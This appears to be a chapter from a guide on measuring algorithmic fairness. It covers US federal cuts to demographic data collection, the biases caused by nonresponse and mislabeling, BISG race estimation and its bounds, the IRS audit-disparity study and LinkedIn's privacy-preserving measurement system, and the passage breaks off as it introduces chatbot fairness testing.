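On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop recognising transgender, nonbinary and intersex people. Since then, about 360 federal data collections have dropped at least one question on gender identity or sexual orientation, according to *Hundreds of federal surveys remove questions about sexual orientation and gender identity* from the Williams Institute, a research centre at UCLA's law school. The institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data* (2026) reports that at least 60 collections also lost questions about sexual orientation, which the order had not explicitly required. Agencies made 83% of the removals as "non-substantive" changes, and only 34 collections went through formal public notice and comment.

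A private company can still ask its customers about gender identity, but evaluators also rely on public surveys, both as test data and to check whether a company's respondents resemble the population. NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025) reports that the bureau took steps to remove gender identity from at least four surveys, including the National Health Interview Survey. Researchers will have less new data for testing, for example, a health-risk model on transgender adults.

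Other changes reduce the incentive to measure disparities at all. A 2025 executive order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that cover disparate impact (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In April 2026 the CFPB changed its lending rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the summary in its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, but a lender that compared approval rates mainly to satisfy federal examiners now has less reason to continue.

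A CFPB rule of May 2026 also reduced the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. It dropped the question about LGBTQ+ ownership and the detailed racial categories, so evaluators can no longer use the data to find differences within a group such as "Asian". It dropped loan prices and reasons for refusal too, so evaluators will still see the broad racial group of a business's owners but not whether they paid more for the same loan.

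In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the employer reports. Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) advised employers that their reporting duties continue unless a final rule removes them. If the reports end, New York City's hiring audits could still use the categories the city borrowed from the EEOC, but employers would have one less reason to keep demographic labels.

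State law limits the effect of these changes. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules against discrimination, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A national lender may find it simpler to keep testing everywhere than to stop in some states.

### Companies that decide not to ask

Companies often avoid collecting demographic data even when the law allows it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations. The participants worked on detecting bias or knew the rules on demographic data. Thirty-four came from for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States.

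Almost all participants described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Almost every company that collected its own data had customers' gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. Few participants outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services had direct access to data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. One product manager in social media said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

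The GDPR makes a similar distinction between race and gender, and it had influenced legal teams even in the United States. Few participants thought it prohibited collection outright, but companies avoided the risk anyway, partly because of the principle that they should collect no more data than they need. As with budgets, a fairness team may have to show that a gap between groups exists before it can get the data needed to detect it.

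Lawyers also worried that if a company measured a gap and had no plan to close it, the result could leak or turn up in a lawsuit, a risk the company could avoid by not testing. Participants said that not collecting the data was often easiest unless the company had made fairness part of its image or was under outside pressure.

Concern about bad publicity could discourage companies from collecting identity data or push them to start. One manager imagined a user responding to a question about race with "now you're asking me if I'm White or Black". But when the public already believed that a service was biased, some companies began collecting limited data because doing nothing had become the bigger risk.

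Teams did not always test for a group even when they had data on it. One researcher said that when they showed a policy team that a product failed for some group, the team answered that the company had no policy on that group and asked, "why are you testing for it?" A substantial minority of participants had set aside work on groups they considered important because their organisations expected them to focus on other groups.

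Firms that sell software to other businesses also lacked identity data, because their customers held it. The maker of a CV-screening program may not know who the applicants are, while the employer knows but can't inspect the model.

Andrus and colleagues used their own contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn to recruit people who had tried to use this kind of data. Their interviews therefore explain companies' reasons well but don't show how many companies share them. Later work found similar obstacles. Privacy rules kept teams in Madaio and colleagues' workshops from collecting users' details, so some considered testing on their coworkers. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, still lists law, privacy and people's reluctance as the main obstacles.

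### People who decline to answer

When companies ask people for demographic data, many don't answer. A participant from US finance told Andrus and colleagues that optional surveys got very low response rates, so the company used the answers only to check data it had compiled or inferred from other sources. A social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse. The consensus was no, and users wanted to know what the company would hide from them as a result.

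The survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues repeats a figure that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta. This is weak evidence about fairness tests, because showing a profile to other users is different from answering a confidential question.

People may be more willing to share demographic data when they can see a benefit. Healthcare staff in the interviews needed the data for treatment anyway, and one compared giving it to donating blood. Patients may still give little detail. Most white and Black patients in the Boston emergency data had only a broad racial label, though some may have found no narrower option that fitted.

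A low response rate makes every estimate noisier, but it does not necessarily bias the gap between groups. The bias comes when people's treatment affects whether they answer. Suppose that a payment platform wrongly holds the payments of a share r of a group. If a is the share of those people who answer a later question about ethnicity, and b is the share of everyone else in the group who answers, then

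measured rate = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

When a and b are equal, they cancel and the measured rate is correct. Here are some invented cases in which the true rates are 20% for a minority and 10% for the majority:

| Who answers | Minority | Majority | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 20% of the minority and 80% of the majority, however the platform treated them | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
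| Half of all customers, except that only a quarter of wrongly treated minority customers answer | 11.1% | 10% | 1.1 points |
| A quarter of wrongly treated customers in both groups, and half of everyone else | 11.1% | 5.3% | 5.8 points |

In the third case, the platform would see almost no gap because the people it had treated worst no longer trusted it with their details. The measured gap can also be too large if angry customers are especially keen to be counted.

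The platform can prevent this by asking people their ethnicity before the decision, if the law allows it. It can also compare the rates of wrongly held payments among people who answered and people who didn't, which requires no ethnicity data. If the rates differ, it should distrust the gap it measured between ethnic groups, though it still won't know how many of the people who didn't answer belong to each group.

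### Records that are wrong or mean something else

Identity labels can mislead even when none are missing. The social media product manager described a gender field with four values: male, female, custom and unknown. "Custom" did not always mean nonbinary. "Unknown" combined people who had refused to answer with people who had never filled in the field, so an evaluator who reported results for "unknown gender" would be describing a group that doesn't exist outside the data.

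Plain mistakes do the most damage to small groups. Imagine 900 people in a majority and 100 in a minority, with true error rates of 10% and 20%. Someone has recorded 5% of each group as belonging to the other. The minority's records now contain 95 of its own members and 45 people from the majority, so its measured error rate is

(95 × 20% + 45 × 10%) / 140 ≈ 16.8%.

The majority's rate barely moves, and mislabeling one record in twenty shrinks the measured gap by a third, from 10 points to 6.7. This assumes that recording mistakes are unrelated to the system's errors. If clerks mislabel the same people the system gets wrong, the measured gap could be further off in either direction.

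Sometimes there is no correct label to compare the record with. In *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) study what happens when researchers and clinics classify people differently. For example, a research team might write "Asian" because a patient reported it, while a clinic might write "Asian" based on a receptionist's impression. They treat neither label as the true one, and ask how much a doctor who uses one system can learn from results reported under the other.

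The error rate for a broad group is often of little help in estimating the rate for a subgroup. Suppose a study finds that a diagnostic tool is wrong for 10% of Asian patients, and a hospital wants the figure for Vietnamese patients, who make up a fifth of the Asian patients in the study. Their error rate would be 10% / 20% = 50% if all the errors fell on them and zero if none did. Without more information, it could be anywhere in between.

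Venkataramani and colleagues suggest recording people under both the old and new categories for a while whenever the categories change. The US government revised its standard racial categories in 2024. A hospital that kept both labels during the changeover could see how people in each old category were reclassified, and whether an apparent change in the gap between groups came from the software or from the new categories.

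### The argument over collecting more

The main argument for collecting identity data is that people can't correct discrimination they can't see. In a healthcare example from interviews by Andrus and colleagues, a model predicted that people who spoke English as a second language would have worse outcomes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish. If the hospital had not recorded language, or had removed it to make the model fairer, staff could easily have missed a fault that had little to do with the software.

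Regulators also use the data. Without the employer reports, the EEOC would lose a tool it has used for decades to decide where to investigate, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency* (2026).

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, draws the opposite conclusion. According to the law firm Littler, she argues that employers who see an imbalance may discriminate unlawfully to remove it, and that those who see none may wrongly assume they are obeying the law. She also cites constitutional concerns and the cost of reporting. Employers could misuse the figures as she describes, but that is a reason to police how they use them. Without figures, it is also harder to catch employers who discriminate against the groups that usually face discrimination.

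Other objections come from people who want to protect the groups concerned. Several practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that they were not confident their own companies would use data collected for fairness tests only for that purpose. A list of customers' sexual orientations would be valuable to advertisers, and a leak could irreversibly out people to their families or employers.

Governments can misuse such records too. A company's promise of confidentiality does not bind a court or a future government. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau's counts of where Japanese Americans lived helped the army to round them up, although the counts were only totals for small areas and included no names. A transgender customer who disclosed her gender identity in 2024 could not have known how federal policy would change in January 2025.

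The burden also falls more heavily on small communities. An evaluator who needs 225 people from each group, as in the earlier calculation, has to recruit three-quarters of a community of 300 but fewer than 1% of a majority of 30,000. Each member of the small community is therefore more likely to be asked for data and to be identified from it. They may gain nothing if the company measures the gap but doesn't fix it. Andrus and colleagues describe a similar dispute about racial data on Covid-19, in which critics feared that the data would do more harm than good without a commitment to act on it.

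The case for collecting identity data is strongest when the attribute is fairly safe to disclose and someone has the authority and money to act on the result. A hospital that asks patients for their preferred language easily meets both conditions, while an online shop that asks customers for their sexual orientation probably doesn't. Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation settle its goal and give a team the power to pursue it before it collects more data.

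### Ways to collect with less risk

The simplest safeguard is to collect answers voluntarily and use them only for the test. The company asks separately from any application form, explains the test, and makes clear that refusing has no consequences. It stores the answers apart from its other records, deletes them after the test, and tells participants what it found. Some of the companies interviewed had already done parts of this when they collected racial data for user studies, with informed consent, payment and strict legal review. The method works less well for a whole customer base because of the low response rates described above.

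A trusted third party can keep the labels away from the company altogether. For the payment platform, this would take three steps:

1. The platform gives each customer a random code and sends the third party a list of codes, marked to show whose payments it wrongly held.
2. Customers tell the third party their ethnicity under the same code.
3. The third party joins the two lists, calculates a rate for each group and returns only the rates.

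Companies have used looser versions of this arrangement. Some gave outside auditors access to data with names replaced by codes, though many auditors and consultants never saw the data. Banks in the interviews usually had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and they kept this data within a compliance team. That team tested each finished model and sent it back if it failed. The separation makes it harder for engineers to game the test, but it leaves them with little idea of what went wrong.

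Handing the data to a third party does not determine which groups to compare or who must fix a gap, and a company may feel less responsible once someone else holds the results. In the EU, the ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent a company that relies on Article 4a from showing its labels to an outside auditor. The three steps above might avoid this, since the platform never holds anyone's ethnicity and the third party could rely on customers' explicit consent.

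Community governance would give people a say over the data collected about them. Before any collection, representatives of a group would agree with the company on what to ask, who may see the answers, what the company will do if it finds a gap, and when the collection must stop. Some practitioners thought people would share more with an organisation that gave them this kind of voice, but this was mostly a hope. The advisory board in Los Angeles is a partial example because it rewrote a housing questionnaire, but control over the collected answers would require more than influence over the questions. A community would also still have to decide who speaks for it.

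Encryption can go further and let a company learn a group's error rate while no single party sees anyone's label. One method splits each label into two random-looking numbers. Suppose that 1 means a person belongs to the group and 0 means she doesn't. Her phone picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to server A. It sends server B whatever number makes the last two digits of the sum equal her label:

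| Person | Label | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Carla | 1 | 15 | 86 |
| Last two digits of the total | 2 | 34 | 68 |

Neither server's column reveals anything on its own. But 34 + 68 = 102, which ends in 02, so the group has two members. If the platform wrongly held Amina's and Ben's payments, each server adds up only those two rows. The totals end in 19 and 82, which sum to 101, so one of the two people affected belongs to the group. The error affected one of the group's two members, a rate of one in two. A real system would use far larger numbers, so that the count would always fit in the digits kept.

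The secrecy fails if the servers' operators pool their columns, so the operators should be organisations with no reason to cooperate. It also fails if the platform can ask about one person at a time, since the "total" would then be her label. To prevent this, the servers need to refuse requests about very small sets of people or add a little random noise to each total. Noise of about 5 hardly matters if the system made 200 errors among 1,000 people, but it would make a count of 3 errors among 12 people too unreliable to use.

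Andrus and colleagues discuss such methods as proposals, not as something their participants were using. They also mention federated learning, in which the data stay where they are and only calculations are shared, but they find its techniques for fairness testing less developed.

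## Estimating group gaps without identity labels

When people haven't supplied identity labels, evaluators in the United States often estimate race from a proxy, such as a surname or address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), began in healthcare research and spread to lending, advertising and tax. It gives the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Even when those probabilities are accurate, they can produce a badly wrong estimate of the gap between groups.

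### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG uses two sets of census figures: the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in each place. It combines them like this:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The evaluator calculates the product for every group, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

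Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain ZIP code. Only the ratio matters, so the place counts as 1 for white people and 3 for Black people. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black, which gives

P(Black | surname, place) = 1.2 / (0.6 + 1.2) = 2/3.

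The surname alone made the person more likely to be white, and the address reversed that.

Bayes's rule requires P(place | race, surname), the chance that a Black person with this surname lives there. The census tables don't include that figure, so BISG uses P(place | race) and assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built for LinkedIn and gives an example of how this assumption can fail. Asian Americans called Kim may be more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. If so, BISG would underestimate the chance that a Kim who lives there is Asian.

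A person's address can also outweigh their surname in a BISG estimate. In one made-up example, BISG gives a person called Washington in a Puerto Rican ZIP code a 90.5% chance of being Hispanic. There is also evidence that the method does worse for younger people, possibly because its census tables date from 2010.

### Why good probabilities can give a wrong gap

Suppose a bank gets equal numbers of loan applications from two areas, North and South, and every applicant is either Black or white. In North, 80% of applicants are Black and the bank approves 54% of applications. In South, 20% of applicants are Black and the bank approves 66% of applications. The bank knows each applicant's area but not their race. The proxy probabilities are exactly right, since an applicant from North has an 80% chance of being Black.

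An evaluator could weight each applicant by these probabilities, counting someone from North as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one:

Black approval rate = 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 66% = 56.4%

white approval rate = 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 66% = 63.6%.

The estimated gap is 7.2 percentage points in favour of white applicants. If the evaluator instead assigns everyone to their more likely group, treating all of North as Black and all of South as white, the estimated gap is 66 − 54 = 12 points.

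Both estimates can be wrong. Each row below is a different way the bank might treat people, and every row produces exactly the approval rates in the bank's records:

| How the bank treats applicants | Black, North | White, North | Black, South | White, South | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same racial gap in both areas | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Approval depends only on area | 54% | 54% | 66% | 66% | 7.2 points |
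| White applicants favoured as far as possible | 42.5% | 100% | 0% | 82.5% | 52 points |
| Black applicants favoured as far as possible | 67.5% | 0% | 100% | 57.5% | −28 points |

The last two rows are far-fetched, but the records don't rule them out. The first row is quite plausible, and its weighted estimate misses almost two-thirds of the gap. Weighting averages Black and white applicants from the same area together, so it misses any difference in how the bank treats them. Better proxies reduce this error. If the areas were 95% and 5% Black, the weighted estimate of the same 20-point gap would be 16.2 points.

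*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each estimate is wrong. Weighting is exact if people with the same proxy values have the same approval rate regardless of race. It understates the gap if white applicants are approved more often than Black applicants with the same proxy values, and overstates it if they are approved less often.

Assigning each person to a single group adds another error, because an area's wealth both predicts race and affects approval. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich area, where 70 people belong to the advantaged group and 30 to the disadvantaged group. It rejects everyone in a poor area, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. Assigning everyone to the majority group in their area puts all the approved people in the advantaged group and all the rejected people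 in the disadvantaged group, so the estimated gap is 100 points. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct 40 points in this example.

Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. The public data omit surnames, so they estimated race from the applicant's neighbourhood alone. Assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement, and the share of applicants with no assigned group rose from 6.5% to 63%. The overstatement was smaller at the lower threshold only because two errors partly cancelled out, which may not happen with other data.

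The CFPB used BISG to support a case over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank, and critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. The mortgage results support that objection when the probabilities are used to assign people to groups, but they also show that using the same probabilities another way can hide a disparity.

### Putting bounds on the gap

A better formula wouldn't solve the bank's problem. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) considered an evaluator with two datasets, one linking proxies to decisions and the other linking proxies to race. They proved that these datasets, however large, can't determine the gap unless the proxies perfectly predict race or the decision, or the evaluator adds strong enough assumptions. The same problem affects gaps in error rates.

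They therefore recommend calculating every gap that fits the data. If a share p of an area's applicants are white and the bank approves a share q of all applicants there, the share who are both white and approved must lie between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

For South, p is 0.8 and q is 0.66, so between 46 and 66 of every 100 applicants are white and approved. For North, the range is 0 to 20. If each area has 100 applicants, the bank approved 120 people in total, of whom between 46 and 86 were white. There are 100 applicants of each race, so the gap is between 46 − 74 = −28 and 86 − 34 = 52 percentage points.

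Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. The bounds always contained the true gap, but they were wide and never ruled out a gap of zero. Assuming that racial patterns change smoothly with income narrowed them only slightly. The bounds were tighter in a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because genetic data predicted patients' race much better than an address.

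An evaluator who wants a narrower range has to make assumptions. In the two-area example, if white applicants do at least as well as Black applicants from the same area, the gap is at least 7.2 points. If applicants of each race also do at least as well in South as in North, the gap is at most 20 points. A range of 7.2 to 20 is far more useful than −28 to 52, but the evaluator needs evidence for both assumptions. The first assumes that the bank doesn't favour Black applicants over white applicants from the same area, so she can't use the resulting range as evidence of that.

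Weighting needs no such guess in one case: when an algorithm makes the decision and the proxies include all the algorithm's inputs. People with the same proxies then get the same decision, so Chen and colleagues' condition for an exact estimate holds. But the evaluator needs outside data that link race to all of those inputs. For a credit model with dozens of inputs, the census tables for surnames and places are not nearly enough.

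*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* takes another approach, called quantification, which estimates how common a group is among a set of people without deciding who belongs to it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies this to group gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program labels 90% of women as women but also 20% of men. It labels 48% of a lender's 1,000 approved applicants as women and 62% of its 1,000 rejected applicants. Correcting for the known mistakes gives

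(0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40% and (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 60%.

So the lender approved 400 women and rejected 600, an approval rate of 40% compared with 60% for men. Using the program's labels without correction would have given a gap of about 14 points instead of 20. The correction works only if the program's error rates are the same for approved and rejected applicants. Estimates based on proxies always seem to need an assumption of this kind.

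### Who gets audited for tax

The most consequential of these estimates concerns the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity, and Treasury economists began working with a team at Stanford, according to the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2023). Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They estimated race with a version of BISG that adds first names and uses small census areas.

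They first found that they could not tell from the bounds of Kallus and colleagues whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. So they narrowed the range by adding assumptions weaker than those needed for a single figure. They estimated that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. That implies that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers' returns and about 0.4% of other people's.

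To check the assumptions, Elzayn and colleagues matched some returns to other government records in which people had stated their own race, and reported that the assumptions held. This check makes the result much more credible than an estimate from proxies alone, but the result still depends on the matched taxpayers being representative of the rest.

Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. A simulated system designed to find wrongly claimed credits, as the main IRS programme is, picked Black claimants more often than others, while one designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind picked them less often. The IRS keeps its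 real selection model confidential, so the simulations can't explain the whole gap, but they identify a policy choice that the agency could change.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) reports that the Treasury has also used an extension of BISG to estimate which racial groups benefit from tax deductions such as the one for mortgage interest. The paper applies its own method to the mortgage interest deduction.

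### LinkedIn's private version

A government can match its records to people's own answers more easily than most companies can. Through a voluntary survey, LinkedIn had self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members. Badrinarayanan and colleagues at the company considered inferring race from members' stated affiliations, but did not want to assign anyone a race. They also tried to correct for differences between members who answered the survey and those who didn't, but decided the results would not be reliable enough. Their system combines the survey with BISG probabilities in six categories, and members can opt out.

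Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the system that LinkedIn now uses. It divides the work between a responsible-AI team, which handles the race data, and the product team whose model is under test:

1. The responsible-AI team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers to another category, then adds BISG estimates. It lowers any probability above 82.5%, so that nobody can pick out the survey answers by their certainty.
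2. Each team encrypts its list of members, and then encrypts the other team's list. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference to the result, so the teams can match records without seeing whose they are.
3. The product team supplies its model's results in an encrypted form that still allows addition. The responsible-AI team multiplies each result by the member's probabilities and adds up the products without being able to read the results.
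4. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates a figure for each group. The teams delete the data on individual members.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being Black, and the model made errors on the first and third. The weighted errors are 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the weighted number of Black members is 1.5, so the error rate is 1.0/1.5, or 67%. Before sending these totals, the responsible-AI team multiplies both by the same random number. If the number is 7, the product team sees 7 and 10.5, which give the same rate without revealing either original total.

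Both teams work for LinkedIn, whereas Airbnb and Meta brought in outside partners for similar measurements. LinkedIn's design therefore protects members better against a curious employee or a leak from one team than against a company decision to combine the data. LinkedIn also requires legal approval and a minimum number of people for each test.

### How far to trust LinkedIn's results

In 2024 Badrinarayanan and colleagues compared BISG's probabilities with the survey answers. Adding first names made little difference. Using first names and surnames without location slightly improved results overall but worsened them for smaller groups, so they kept the standard version. They also estimated, without the encryption, that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier LinkedIn analysis based only on the survey found 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between the two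 groups is similar in both analyses, but the percentages for each group differ by more than 11 points. The two samples are not comparable, and senior people may have been more willing to answer the survey, which could explain part of the difference.

Osoba and colleagues checked the 2026 system's encrypted arithmetic on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. All nine figures they report were within 0.0003 of the true values, which is good evidence that encryption does not distort the calculation. The test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the race estimates, because the artificial data made race unrelated to the results.

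The researchers then report two measurements of real products. One product ranks members, and they tested whether members of historically marginalised groups (Black, Hispanic and Native American) ranked below less relevant candidates. They found no significant sign of this in the top six places. They used only two broad groups because comparing all six racial and ethnic groups would have needed far more data. The other product recommends items, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly among the six groups.

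Both results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Many members have names and addresses that fit several groups, and weighting these members shrinks any gap towards zero, as in the two-area example. LinkedIn has also not adjusted the census figures to match its membership. The confidence intervals are too narrow because they account for chance in the sample of members but not for errors in the race estimates. The rule for declaring a disparity requires that two groups' intervals not overlap. With 96% intervals and equally precise estimates, the gap would have to exceed about 4.1 standard errors of one group's figure, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary test of a single pair. This is a reasonable guard against false alarms among 15 pairs of groups, but it makes moderate gaps easy to miss.

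The recommendation test also left out people outside the United States, because BISG covers only that country, and LinkedIn excluded residents of some states because of privacy laws. Every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test data, which suggests that the members in the test differed from the product's users as a whole.

Osoba and colleagues call the system proof that private measurement is possible at industrial scale, which seems right. But testing and debugging it took at least ten times as much effort as for an ordinary system. Using it in Europe would be even harder, because European countries have no equally settled set of ethnic categories.

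### Guessing gender

Another objection to estimating gender from a name or face is that the estimate can misgender people. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that critics and defenders often answer different questions. One is whether a prediction is legitimate, meaning that it should have any authority over a person, and the other is whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what the evaluator wants to know.

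They agree with the critics about legitimacy. People have the right to say what their own gender is, and a prediction overrides that right even when it is correct. Prediction also reinforces the idea that gender can be read from a face or a name, and it usually offers only two options. They call every gender prediction illegitimate to some degree, including "imputation", their term for predictions used only to study disparities across many people.

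Even an illegitimate guess at someone's gender can support a valid measurement, because much sexism responds to how a person appears. A man who harasses women on the street targets people he takes for women, however they identify, and a recruiter reading a CV may react only to the first name. As with observed race, the relevant gender is the one the recruiter perceives, so an evaluator could ask recruiters which gender they associate with each name and compare callbacks by that gender. This also makes the statistics easier, because two applicants called Alex with identical CVs look the same to the recruiter whatever their gender. That is close to the condition under which weighting is exact.

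Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism to explain the limits of imputation. Traditional sexism targets women and femininity, and imputation can sometimes measure it. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people, and Dong and Wang consider imputation unsuitable for measuring it. A program that labels applicants only as men or women has no group for nonbinary applicants, and if it labels transgender women as women, the average for all women hides discrimination against them.

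They would allow imputation only where it brings a benefit that no other reasonable method can. They ask evaluators to keep the claim narrow ("perceived gender based on this name"), choose suitable inputs, and report only aggregates. They also recommend using the program's raw scores, as in the weighted estimates above, instead of assigning each person to a single category.

Their examples show how much the setting matters. An image generator's pictures don't show real people, so an evaluator who counts how many of the "doctors" look like men misgenders no one, though the count may still reinforce stereotypes. Films do show real people, and a program that analyzes only their faces misses voices, dialogue and clothing. Matching the actors to their published biographies would probably work better. They find nothing that substantially reduces the illegitimacy of inferring identity from real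 people's names.

The distinction is persuasive, but the evaluator still has to make the hardest judgement, weighing harm to transgender and nonbinary people against a benefit that may go mostly to others. Dong and Wang acknowledge that researchers have too often noted the harm and carried on anyway. Asking people their gender, where that is possible and safe, avoids most of the dilemma.

### What to report when labels are incomplete

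Many evaluators have identity labels for only some people. A gap calculated from those people alone can mislead if the rest differ from them, as in the earlier example of customers who decline to answer. An audit report should therefore give at least the share of people with labels and the range of gaps possible given the missing labels.

Suppose that a bank has 1,000 applicants and approves 60% of them. Among those whose race it knows, half are white and half Black, with approval rates of 70% and 50%. To find the largest possible gap, assume that every unlabelled applicant whom the bank approved is white and every one whom it rejected is Black. For the smallest, assume the reverse:

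| Applicants with labels | Gap among them | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | 8 points | 28 points |
| 50% | 20 points | −38 points | 59 points |
| 6% | 20 points | −92 points | 95 points |

All three reports could give the same headline gap of 20 points. With labels for 90% of applicants, the bank can be sure that white applicants did better. With labels for half of them, or for only 6%, the share LinkedIn had, it can't be sure without making assumptions about the rest. Proxies can narrow the range of possible gaps, but the evaluator should then also name the proxies, say whether people were weighted or assigned to groups, and state any assumptions. In the two-area example, an honest evaluator could publish 7.2 points, 12 points, or a range of 7.2 to 20, and readers couldn't reconcile these results without those details.

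A small random sample can be more informative than proxies for a much larger group. If the bank in the two-area example asked 1,000 randomly chosen applicants for their race and all of them answered, its estimate of a true 20-point gap would have a standard error of about 3 points. The bank could then report a gap of roughly 14 to 26 points. Surnames and addresses for a million applicants would not provide that certainty, because the uncertainty in the proxy estimate doesn't come from sample size. If some applicants refuse to answer, the bank can calculate a range for them as in the table. It can also use the answers to test the assumptions behind a proxy estimate for everyone else, much as the tax researchers did.

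### Training without demographics

Developers can also try to protect badly served groups without identifying their members. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Training "without demographics" instead minimises the average loss among the worst-served people, such as the worst-served tenth, regardless of which groups they belong to.

Suppose that a developer can choose between two models for 1,000 people:

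| | Loss for 900 people | Loss for the other 100 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.70 |
| Model B | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.74 |

Ordinary training selects model A, which has the lower average loss, while training for the worst-served tenth selects model B. In these data, no group of 100 or more people can have an average loss above 3.0 under model B, because no such group can do worse on average than the 100 worst-served people. This limit applies to older women, people with limited English and groups nobody has thought of, as long as each group includes at least 100 people. It doesn't apply to a group of 20, and it may not hold for new people who differ from those in the training data.

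The method also has a practical weakness. The people with the highest losses may have them because of mistakes in their records, and the model may then fit those mistakes and perform worse for everyone else.

The method also cannot show whether a group gap remains. If the 100 worst-served people under model B are all the Black people in the data, their average loss is 3.0 and everyone else's is 1.6. If those 100 people instead come from every racial group in proportion to its size, there is no racial gap. The training results would be the same in both cases, so the developer would still need labels, or a defensible estimate of them, to distinguish the two.

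## Tests that assign an identity to the input

An evaluator who has no group labels for real people can test a system on invented people and assign their identities. This is particularly useful for chatbots and image generators, because one model serves so many purposes that nobody can list its direct stakeholders in advance. A chatbot may help with a child's homework, a tenant's complaint and a doctor's notes, unlike the fraud detector in the earlier example, which had one job and a known set of senders.

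*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly the list grows. If a user called Lakisha asks ChatGPT to write a reference for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard, the answer affects Lakisha, Emily and Harvard. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, sorted about 11.4 million real requests, and their 66 common tasks covered only 30% of them. The developer also rarely knows who the affected people are. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, and it may have no information about someone like Emily beyond what the user types.

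OpenAI's researchers chose to test for fairness to the user, the one stakeholder present in every conversation. They call this "first-person fairness" and distinguish it from "third-person" fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges. The choice is practical, but it leaves out other people whom a conversation may affect.

### Two CVs and one difference

Economists devised the basic test for human employers. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The version for language models has four steps:

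1. Write a prompt, or take a real one.
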